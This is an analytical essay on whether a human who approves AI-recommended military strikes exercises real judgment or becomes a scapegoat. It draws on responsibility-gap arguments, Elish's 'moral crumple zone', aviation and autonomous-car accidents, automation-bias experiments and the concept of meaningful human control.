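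Schieman defends a similar view in *The Soldier's Share*, using the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had waived Green's criminal record to enlist him, and he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. On a screening form, he listed killing Iraqis as his only interest. Schieman argues that the leaders who left him on duty were also morally to blame, and that this doesn't lessen Green's own guilt. Likewise, commanders who deploy a weapon despite signs that it can't tell civilians from fighters are to blame for what follows.

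The comparison works for the commanders' share of the blame, but it leaves out Green's. When a soldier commits murder, a court can try both the soldier and the negligent officer, but with a machine it can try only the officer. Schieman answers that the machine is a tool, so the people who delegated the task to it are responsible and have greater duties of foresight and competence.

Wood (2024) similarly holds that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that commanders must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, and that those who authorise one they can't reliably understand remain culpable. Filler also argues that an audit trail supplies the evidence against them.

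If these writers are right, accountability doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The officer who launched the weapon can answer for the attack, and may have been better placed to judge. Heller points out that people who program and activate weapons decide before the fighting starts, with time to think, whereas someone controlling a weapon in real time decides under pressure. His point is about compliance with the law, but it seems to apply to blame as well, because an officer who spent a week deciding whether to trust the software had a much better chance of getting it right than an approver with thirty seconds.

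Responsibility can also disappear when people share it. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how this happens in ordinary airstrikes. The person who estimated the casualties feels that the commander pushed for a low number, the commander believes the intelligence was good, and everyone can blame a flaw in the file. Requiring one named person to approve the strike is partly an attempt to prevent this.

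### Is approving an attack the same as deciding on it?

The argument for human approval starts from the worry that no person decided to attack this particular truck. Having a person approve the attack solves that problem only if approving an attack amounts to deciding on it.

Sparrow thought in 2007 that requiring human approval would avoid the responsibility problem he had raised until faster combat and vulnerable communication links led armies to remove the human. He added that a version of the problem arises even when a human has the last word. He described a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons that mark each object as friend or foe, and asked whether we can still hold the pilot responsible for firing if an icon is wrong.

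One might answer that commanders always rely on others. A general who orders a strike on the advice of intelligence staff hasn't checked the photographs, but has still decided to strike. However, the general can ask the analysts how sure they are, and an inquiry can later ask them why they were wrong. The approver has only a label on a screen, which can't be held responsible for a mistake.

Suppose two approvers see the same truck, whose cargo the software has labeled "rockets". One compares the shapes in the back with what rockets look like, considers that they might be pipes, and concludes that the software is probably right. The other reads the label and clicks to approve. Their log entries are identical, and both satisfy a rule that a human must approve the attack, but only the first approver formed their own judgment about what was in the truck.

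## How can a human approver become a scapegoat?

Investigators could easily stop once they see from the log that a named person approved the strike on the truck. That person is a soldier whom the army can summon the next morning, while the people who wrote the software may work for a contractor in another country.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the human can take the blame while the technology keeps its reputation. Elish says this can happen by accident or on purpose. It differs from ordinary scapegoating because blaming the human protects a machine and the people who designed and bought it.

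### How blame reaches the operator

The idea grew out of Elish and Hwang's (2015) history of aircraft autopilots, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* In 1947, an American military plane flew itself from Newfoundland to England on instructions from punched cards, while most of the crew played cards and read books. Flying became much safer as automation spread and took over more control, but pilots spent more of each flight watching instruments.

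The formal duty stays with the person. An American regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft, even when someone or something else is flying it. Elish and Hwang found that courts had blamed pilots both for misusing autopilots and for not using them. In one case, a small plane crashed in the wake of a large jet, and the court held the pilot responsible because the autopilot would have corrected for the turbulence if he had switched it on. In another, an autopilot's manufacturer escaped liability for an unguarded switch because it had warned in the manual that someone might knock the switch.

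Court rulings have been mixed, however. Manufacturers have lost cases when enough evidence of a malfunction survived the crash. The defendant was often the airline, so holding the pilot responsible has sometimes meant that the airline paid.

The failure then happens at the handover. An autopilot flies the plane in ordinary conditions and returns control to the pilots when something goes wrong, which is when flying is hardest. By then the pilots' attention may have drifted, and they may have had little recent practice. American guidance for certifying autopilots on small aircraft allows a pilot three seconds to start correcting a malfunction during a climb, cruise or descent, and one second on approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported those figures.

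Finally, an inquiry works backwards from the crash to the last human who could have prevented it. If the autopilot disconnected when it should have and gave the pilot the required time, it counts as having worked, which leaves the pilot as the only component that could have failed.

### Air France Flight 447

Elish's most detailed example of this is the 2009 crash of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The plane went down in the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

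The A330's computers normally override any pilot command that would make the plane stall. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. During the flight, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot can't work without that measurement, so it disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually, and the plane switched to a mode without stall protection.

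One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled back on the stick, probably in panic, and the nose rose. A recorded voice announced a stall. The remedy is to lower the nose, but he kept pulling. The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees, and a stall begins at around 10. The angle reached 23 degrees and later 41. The other pilot tried to take over, but the controls were designed in a way that kept each pilot from feeling what the other was doing. At one point, one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

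At 41 degrees the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, while raising it silenced the warning. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

The pilots were partly at fault. More than a minute into the emergency, they were still above 30,000 feet and could have recovered. But two of the three had done most of their flying in Airbus aircraft, where pilots mainly monitor, and had little practice flying by hand. Airbus also knew that the speed sensors on this model could ice up. It had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

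The French investigators listed the sensors, the feedback from the controls, the training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news reports led with the pilots, and one CNN story did not mention the known sensor problem until its second half. In this case, then, the pilots became the crumple zone mostly through press coverage. Elish says her article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, although she expects those perceptions to influence liability.

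The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 came closer to producing a legal scapegoat. A self-driving test car killed a woman who was wheeling her bicycle across the road. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. The safety driver behind the wheel was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors cleared the company of criminal liability but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She may well have been watching a television programme, so she wasn't blameless, but she was the only person charged with a crime.

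Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands too quickly. The press and the courts focused on the software and the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, and because the technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong.

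Like the technicians, the truck's approver had no warning of an error, because no alarm sounded and a wrong label looks exactly like a right one. But the approver had a picture, which the technicians did not, so investigators with a week to examine it can enlarge it, see pipes, and ask why the approver missed them.

### What an approval rule adds

An approver in effect signs for every strike. Tesla proposed something similar for drivers in 2015, when it suggested that they "sign off" on each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. The click takes almost no effort, but it is excellent evidence that the driver approved the change. A commentary in Responsible Statecraft argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target is ratifying a recommendation "whose premises they cannot inspect". If so, the approval puts the officer's name on a judgment they had no means of making.

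The chain of command matters because armies mostly investigate their own strikes, whereas air crashes usually go to an agency that neither built the plane nor employed the pilot. The officer who orders a strike inquiry may have chosen the software or may report to someone who did. Finding that one approver was careless would do little harm to that officer, but finding that thirty seconds was too short would cast doubt on every other strike approved under the same limit. Elish and Hwang describe pilot error as the most convenient explanation for everyone except the pilot, and commanders have the same incentive to blame the approver.

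Secrecy makes the approver's defence harder. The approver might argue that the software had been right all week, or that it often confused pipes with rockets and nobody had warned them. Either argument would depend on logs and error rates that are probably classified. Similarly, plaintiffs in civil aviation cases rarely win against autopilot manufacturers without physical evidence.

But secrecy can also protect the approver, because the public never learns their name. Outsiders seldom even know that software was involved. According to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, the first publicly known victim of a strike with officially acknowledged AI-assisted targeting was Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. Identifying him took an investigation by the *Independent* and the monitoring group Airwars.

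### Whom do people blame?

Elish's cases are a handful of famous accidents, so they don't show how often people blame the human. Experiments can at least test whether people tend to do so when the facts are held constant.

Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described imaginary crashes in cars with two drivers. The primary driver steered, and the secondary driver monitored and could override the primary. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into a pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the secondary driver, whether human or machine. In other stories, both drivers erred, the primary by heading for the pedestrian and the secondary by failing to intervene.

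When the human and the machine both erred, people blamed the human more. In the first two studies, with 786 and 382 American participants, the difference was about 17 points on a 100-point scale that combined blame with causal responsibility. Having a human in the car also reduced the blame on the machine. A machine that drove at the pedestrian scored 68 when its backup was another machine, but 57 when its backup was a human.

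That is close to the truck case, where the software erred and the human failed to correct it. But the gap fell to about 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles, and to 2.6 points when Awad and colleagues repeated that version with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The last figure is probably the best guide to public opinion. It shows a bias, but one that seems too small to explain scapegoating by itself.

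Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked 50 people to judge an AI system and its human user in the same story. They rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a military story based on Sparrow's example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs the soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human for half the participants and an AI for the rest. Participants held the human pilot much more responsible than the AI, though the AI's average score was also above the midpoint of the scale. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending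 the human. The combined blame for the general and pilot was nearly the same in both versions.

Participants in the American and German samples held the general clearly responsible when he sent an AI, but not when he sent a human. The human subordinate seems to have taken blame that would otherwise have fallen on the general. An approver might likewise take blame that would otherwise fall on whoever set the thirty seconds. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the pilot in the story deliberately committed a war crime, while the truck's approver made a mistake.

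In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues studied a more ordinary military dilemma. A drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI must decide whether to fire at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel and risk a terrorist attack. Among participants who were willing to judge the machines morally, more than 80 percent said the agent should fire, whichever agent it was. But people blamed the human pilot less for firing than for cancelling, apparently because superiors had approved the strike. They were less ready to see a machine as part of a chain of command and excuse it for that reason. So a person's place in a military hierarchy can reduce the blame they receive for going along with a strike and increase it if they refuse.

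Approvers may also judge themselves differently from how others judge them. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and they had seven seconds to choose. In the last emergency, every option led to a crash. People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but having two options rather than six made no significant difference.

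The one-option group could reject the software's proposal, but did so only 22 times in about 700 decisions. Rejecting it solved nothing in the experiment, whereas the truck's approver has a better alternative, because the truck drives on if they refuse. Still, if approvers come to believe that the software has already decided, they may feel little responsibility for strikes that an inquiry will attribute to them. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may offer "pseudo-choices" to keep a human nominally responsible, and that overseers can end up as scapegoats.

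None of these experiments had outsiders divide the blame for a strike that a person approved on an AI's mistaken advice. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* uses a closer setting, in which military cadets play drone operators and decide alongside an AI whether to attack. But it examines the cadets' own choices and sense of agency, not whom other people would blame.

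### Kunduz and Kabul

If armies tend to scapegoat the person who approved a strike, we would expect to see this in cases where humans clearly made the decision. Two American strikes in Afghanistan provide a rough test.

In October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières, killing at least 42 people. The crew had been looking for a different building, which Taliban fighters had reportedly occupied. The coordinates they received led them to an empty field, so they searched for a building that matched the description and settled on the hospital. The commander of the American ground force authorised the attack. The military later disciplined 16 people, including a general. It removed one officer from command and gave the others reprimands, counselling or retraining. Nobody faced criminal charges because, the military said, the strike was unintentional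 and so was not a war crime. Médecins Sans Frontières said the punishments were too light for the harm done.

The Kabul strike of August 2021 resembles the case of the plumber. American personnel watched a white Toyota for hours and concluded that its driver was preparing a bomb attack. He was an aid worker, and the supposed explosives were probably water containers. The missile killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force investigation found errors, including confirmation bias, but no violation of the law. In December 2021 the defense secretary accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish nobody.

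*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) lists the Kunduz and Kabul strikes alongside the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The United States called Kunduz a "tragic incident" and Kabul a "tragic mistake", phrases that don't identify anyone responsible. Such leniency was not unusual. According to Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?*, reporting by Azmat Khan and others found that the American military rarely faced consequences when it failed to tell civilians from fighters.

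Neither case looks like scapegoating. Those disciplined over Kunduz included a general, and nobody was punished over Kabul. The incentive to blame a subordinate seems to have been weaker than the incentives that favoured the approver. An army needs people who will go on approving strikes, and they may hesitate if it prosecutes their colleagues for honest mistakes. A trial would also let the defence ask about intelligence, training and rules that commanders would rather not discuss in public. Heller's argument about mistaken attacks also implies that prosecutors would struggle to prove a war crime.

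Two cases from one country are weak evidence, and other governments have behaved differently. In 2023 an Iranian court gave the commander of the air defence unit that shot down a Ukrainian airliner a much longer sentence than the nine other people it convicted.

The Afghan strikes also did not involve an automated system whose reputation someone wanted to protect, which Elish's theory requires. No contractor stood to lose future sales if investigators blamed the process that led to Kunduz. If a targeting program had labelled the hospital a target, its makers and the officers who had championed it would have had a reason to emphasise that a human gave the order. Such programs could therefore make scapegoating more likely than the older record suggests. But they could also let the approver's superiors blame a software fault and punish no one.

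### Scapegoated or shielded?

The investigators' choices about what to examine and whom to leave alone are better evidence than the punishment itself of whether an approver was held accountable or made a scapegoat, because an approver can deserve some punishment in either case.

Suppose the army reprimands the person who approved the strike on the truck and publishes a finding that the approver "failed to verify the target". That finding is weak evidence of fault if investigators never tested whether a competent person could have verified the target in thirty seconds. If they also never interviewed the officer who set that time limit, and the army starts using the same software again the following week without changing it, the approver is probably a scapegoat.

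Shielding has different signs, mainly that the army announces that everyone followed procedure and closes the file. The army might be right that the approver did nothing wrong. But if the procedure allowed thirty seconds for a decision and two civilians died, someone should have to defend the procedure. In a case of shielding, nobody does, and the army treats the approver's innocence as a reason to end the inquiry.

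The army can also blame "human error" without naming or punishing anyone. Elish's mechanism would then protect the software's reputation while doing very little harm to the approver, who keeps their job. An observer who counted only prosecutions would miss it.

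## Can the people who approve attacks exercise real judgment?

Whether the person who approved the strike on the truck deserves blame for missing the pipes depends partly on whether a competent person would have noticed them in thirty seconds. Psychologists have spent decades studying people who check the work of machines, and a few have recently run experiments on tasks that resemble approving an attack. The results of these experiments look contradictory. In one, people changed most of their answers when a robot disagreed with them at random. In another, trainee officers seemed to ignore the software.

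Much of the difference probably comes from what people can see for themselves. They often use their own judgment, though not always well, when they can look at the evidence and know that the machine makes mistakes, but most defer to it when they are unsure and have no way to check.

### What a reviewer adds

Reviewers improve a list of targets only if they are more likely to reject a wrong target than a right one.

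Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch 30 percent of the wrong targets and mistakenly reject 5 percent of the correct ones. They then approve 925 targets, 855 correct and 70 wrong. About 7.6 percent of the strikes are wrong, compared with 10 percent without review, and a person has signed off on each of the 70 mistakes.

If the reviewers instead catch 80 percent of the errors, the number of wrong targets they approve falls to 20 out of 875, or about 2.3 percent.

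More generally, let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch, and *r* the share of correct targets that they reject. The share of approvals that are wrong is then

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]

If *c* equals *r*, this equals *e*, so the review has reduced the number of strikes without making them more accurate. Reviewers who can't tell wrong targets from correct ones, and reject 30 percent of both, are more cautious than the first group, but they approve the same 70 wrong targets and only 630 correct ones.

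A rejection rate is therefore also poor evidence of judgment. The reviewers in the first example reject 75 of 1,000 targets, and an army could cite that figure to show that its people don't approve everything. But reviewers who rejected 75 targets at random would have the same rejection rate, and they would typically approve more than 90 of the 100 wrong targets.

### Why checking a machine is hard

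In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a founding paper in this field, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She cited research suggesting that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Researchers measure this *loss of vigilance* by asking people to look out for rare signals and counting how many they miss as the session goes on. It mostly threatens people on the loop, who may sit through a whole night shift before they need to stop an attack, whereas an approver in the loop at least has to respond to every target.

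*Complacency* means not checking a machine closely enough, usually because it has worked well so far. In a typical experiment, participants steer by hand while a computer monitors some gauges, and researchers count how many of the computer's failures the participants notice. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that people become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. An approver who is also answering the radio and writing up the previous strike would be at risk.

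Reliable software can make complacency worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. So if engineers halve the program's error rate, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. The approver of the truck strike had seen correct labels all week, which was a good reason to trust the next one but can also lead a person to stop looking at the picture.

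*Automation bias* can lead people to follow a machine's wrong instruction, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment in which participants monitored gauges while doing a tracking task. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed incorrect instructions from the computer, even though they could have checked other evidence that contradicted those instructions.

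People can also lose *situation awareness*, their grasp of what is going on around them. Researchers often measure it by pausing a simulation and asking participants what is happening. Someone who receives only the answer misses what they would have learned by working through the decision. The truck's approver saw a box and a label, but an analyst who had followed the truck for an hour might have seen it leave a builder's yard.

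Time pressure and workload aggravate these problems. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, 2010), participants doing a missile-planning task used the software significantly more often under time pressure, although their general strategy didn't change significantly. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the operators of American Patriot missile batteries had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. Cummings also blames confusing displays and poor training, so a longer veto period might not have saved the aircrew.

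### Redirecting missiles and identifying aircraft

*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* describes one of the earliest experiments on a weapons task. The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend which missile to send to a new target. They trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half and gave them a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student chose a missile twice, once with symbols that ranked the best three options and once without. For half the students, the briefing included intelligence that the computer's formula couldn't take into account and that made its top recommendation wrong.

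Students decided significantly faster when the prototype recommended a missile. Overall, the recommendations made no significant difference to how often students were right, but they made significantly more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right, even though the briefing contained the information they needed. Cummings and Guerlain decided that the next prototype should list the missiles that could reach the target but not recommend one.

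*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, said to come from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong.

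People who knew least about AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of switching their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the overconfidence of people who know a little about a subject. If they are right, a short introductory course could make an approver's judgment worse.

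But a switch isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. Participants were also bad at the task, which gave them good reason to listen to an adviser. On average they got 2.65 out of five practice questions right, little better than tossing a coin.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 civilians in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the picture against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. Counting only the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

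The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested their adviser was. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers told them it had been extensively tested and trained, and 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. The civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military education made the difference. The cadets were already better at recognising aircraft, scoring 77 percent in practice against the civilians' 52, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, when more people had used AI. The gap remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but those adjustments don't account for West Point selecting its students.

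### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results, from a simulated drone mission with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 Americans online. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, and a symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

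In a study of students and online participants, a robot disagreed at random with half of their identifications. It had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, and the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. Even so, when the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58 percent of the time and the online participants 67 percent. The students' accuracy fell from 72 percent in their first answers to 54 percent after the robot disagreed, and the online participants' accuracy fell from 65 percent to 41 percent.

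These people had the final say over every strike and mostly used it to repeat what the robot said. They may not have been foolish to do so. The photograph no longer showed the symbol, so they could check the robot's answer only against their own memory, and those who changed their answer to match the robot's had been only about 50 percent confident in their first one. Online participants also rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If the robot had been as good as they thought, deferring to it would have been sensible.

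A person who defers to a machine because someone presented it as competent has misjudged the machine, and whoever presented it that way shares responsibility for the mistake. The person who approved the attack on the truck might have been in the same position if the pipes appeared only as a grey smudge, but the comparison is weaker if the picture was clear.

Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be more likely to resist bad advice to kill than bad advice to hold fire, which would make a human approver somewhat safer than the headline figures imply.

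### When soldiers distrust the machine

Other experiments found the opposite problem, *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to accept it. The largest military study so far, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of aversion in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would do a lot of harm to civilians. The experiments found no automation bias.

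The experiment is important evidence because many legal scholars had assumed that soldiers would defer to the software. However, it compared trust in software with trust in human analysts, and someone can trust software less than an analyst and still trust it too much. Willingness to approve attacks also doesn't show whether participants would have caught a wrong target. Reviewers who reject 30 percent of all targets, regardless of whether the targets were correct, would also seem reluctant to approve. Shereshevsky himself cautions against relying on a single study.

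In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues measured whether decisions were right or wrong. In 2024, they asked 81 Australian trainee officers to control a simulated remote gun that protected fellow soldiers. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, carrying either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera. Some clips had labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

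Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. The trainees could see the object for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. With only 81 participants, the estimates are imprecise, so labels may have had a modest effect that the experiment missed.

The trainees ignored the software but still judged poorly. In one set of clips, they were far less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, so they apparently shot at many people who posed no threat. A correct "camera" label could have helped them, but there is no sign that it did.

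*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advice on an ethical military decision, similarly reports that no participant described blindly following the robot and that several doubted a computer could understand morality. This is weaker evidence, because few people would say they follow anything blindly.

Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, they would have had to reject almost nine-tenths of its correct advice. That is hard to believe unless the count includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI.

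Distrust can kill people, though. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Cummings puts more weight on the display. The crew thought the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. The screen didn't show the rate of climb, so they would have had to calculate it from altitude readings taken at different times, in the middle of a battle. On either account, a human was in the loop, and the system had better information than the crew acted on.

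### What helps

*Independent information* has the best support. Cummings and Guerlain describe a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse. The study's researchers recommended that a system that isn't perfectly reliable should display the state of the aircraft and let the pilot decide what to do. The Australian results also fit this, since people who could see a rifle or a camera didn't need the label. For the truck, independent information might mean the raw video or a second source, such as a report from someone on the road.

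Deciding before seeing the machine's answer may well help people exercise real judgment, but participants in Holbrook's experiments did this and still gave way to the robot about six times in ten. Nobody in those experiments saw the robot's answer first, so we can't tell how much worse they would have done. Holbrook and colleagues cite another experiment, on planning healthy meals, in which steps that force people to think, such as making them wait before they see the advice, reduced overtrust. Someone with thirty seconds to approve a strike would have less time to check the label if they had to form their own opinion first.

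In the Israeli study, more detailed explanations made people more willing to approve the software's targets, closing the gap between software and human analysts. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the targets were right. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An explanation helps an approver catch errors if it gives them something to check. Unlike "94 percent confidence", the description "long cylinders in the truck bed" might lead an approver to consider whether the objects are pipes.

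*Training and experience* have mixed results. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, and people with the most AI background switched less than those with a little. But Cummings notes conflicting findings on whether training reduces automation bias, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, says the design of cockpit systems contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Changing the routine may help more than instruction. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, periodically returning control to the operator is a well-established way to prevent complacency. A targeting cell could do something similar by having analysts work through some targets without the software.

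People seem to judge more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. Cummings describes a flight-simulator experiment in which some participants knew that they would have to justify their strategies and results. They followed fewer wrong instructions, missed fewer problems that the computer hadn't flagged, and performed better overall.

But participants in that experiment had a way to check the computer. The prospect of a court martial can't give an approver a clearer image or more time, and an approver who can't tell good targets from bad ones could respond to it only by rejecting more of both. That would spare some civilians but also prevent many lawful strikes, and commanders might not tolerate it for long.

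### From the laboratory to combat

None of these experiments measured how often serving approvers catch errors in a live targeting system, which is the rate required for the calculation. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for identifying threats. The Tomahawk students worked on paper, and the cadets completed an online survey for a few bonus points.

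Real approvers have some advantages. They train for longer, they may be able to ask a colleague or a lawyer, and they know that the people on the screen are real. Before a planned strike, analysts and legal advisers have usually checked the target too.

Other differences make the real task harder. Experimenters gave wrong advice often, to have enough errors to study. In an army with decent software, errors would be rarer, and an approver might go days without seeing one. The approver may also be tired, frightened, or angry about yesterday's casualties. Kahn and colleagues also point out that if standing orders tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the results could be bad even if no individual is biased.

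These experiments also don't test people working at the speed that makes the software attractive. Most gave people as long as they liked to respond to the advice. In Gaza, some Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, though Kahn and colleagues think this claim was probably wrong. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) quote the American admiral Brad Cooper as saying in March 2026 that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days.

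Greater speed also means more targets, and better reviewers may not make up for that. Shereshevsky gives the hypothetical example of a traditional process that identifies 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Suppose a tenth of the targets are wrong in both cases. Poor reviewers who catch 30 percent of the errors in the traditional process would approve seven wrong targets a year, while good reviewers who catch 80 percent of the AI system's errors would approve one every day.

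## What separates real control from a nominal approval?

An approver who catches few errors can still satisfy every rule that requires a human to approve an attack. The campaigners who first demanded "meaningful human control" were objecting partly to approvals that involve no judgment, but people often take the phrase to mean only that someone must approve each strike.

### The button and the light

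The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law and helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. But in its own guidance, his ministry had described a drone that finds a target and reports to a human supervisor. The ministry called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire by itself, and thought this could be entirely legal.

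In April 2013 Article 36's paper on British policy asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. Setting the limits of a mission wasn't enough, it argued, because somebody always does that. It made three demands:

- The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the purpose of the mission, the weapon's likely effects, and why anyone or anything has suggested this object as a target.
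- An operator must take a positive action to start the attack.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Clicking "approve" is a positive action, but it may not amount to control. In November 2013, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* gave the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, without any other information. This person is in the loop, but Article 36 said that being in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control.

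Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, turned the example into a premise. They start from two claims: that a machine shouldn't apply force without any human control, and that pressing a button at a computer's prompt, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", doesn't count as control. They then list what control needs:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
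- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate
- timely human action, and the potential to intervene in time
- accountability to a certain standard

One of the Patriot accidents in 2003 shows why the person controlling a weapon needs to understand the technology. After a battery shot down a British aircraft, the US Army ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, recounts that this order automatically triggered an engagement, and that the officer either didn't know it would or forgot. The missile hit an American jet. The officer had taken the deliberate step that the procedure required without realising that it was a decision to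 fire.

Timing matters because the user's information about the target area goes out of date. Roff and Moyes want the user to act while that information is still relevant. The larger the area a weapon searches and the longer it searches, the less its user can know about what it will hit.

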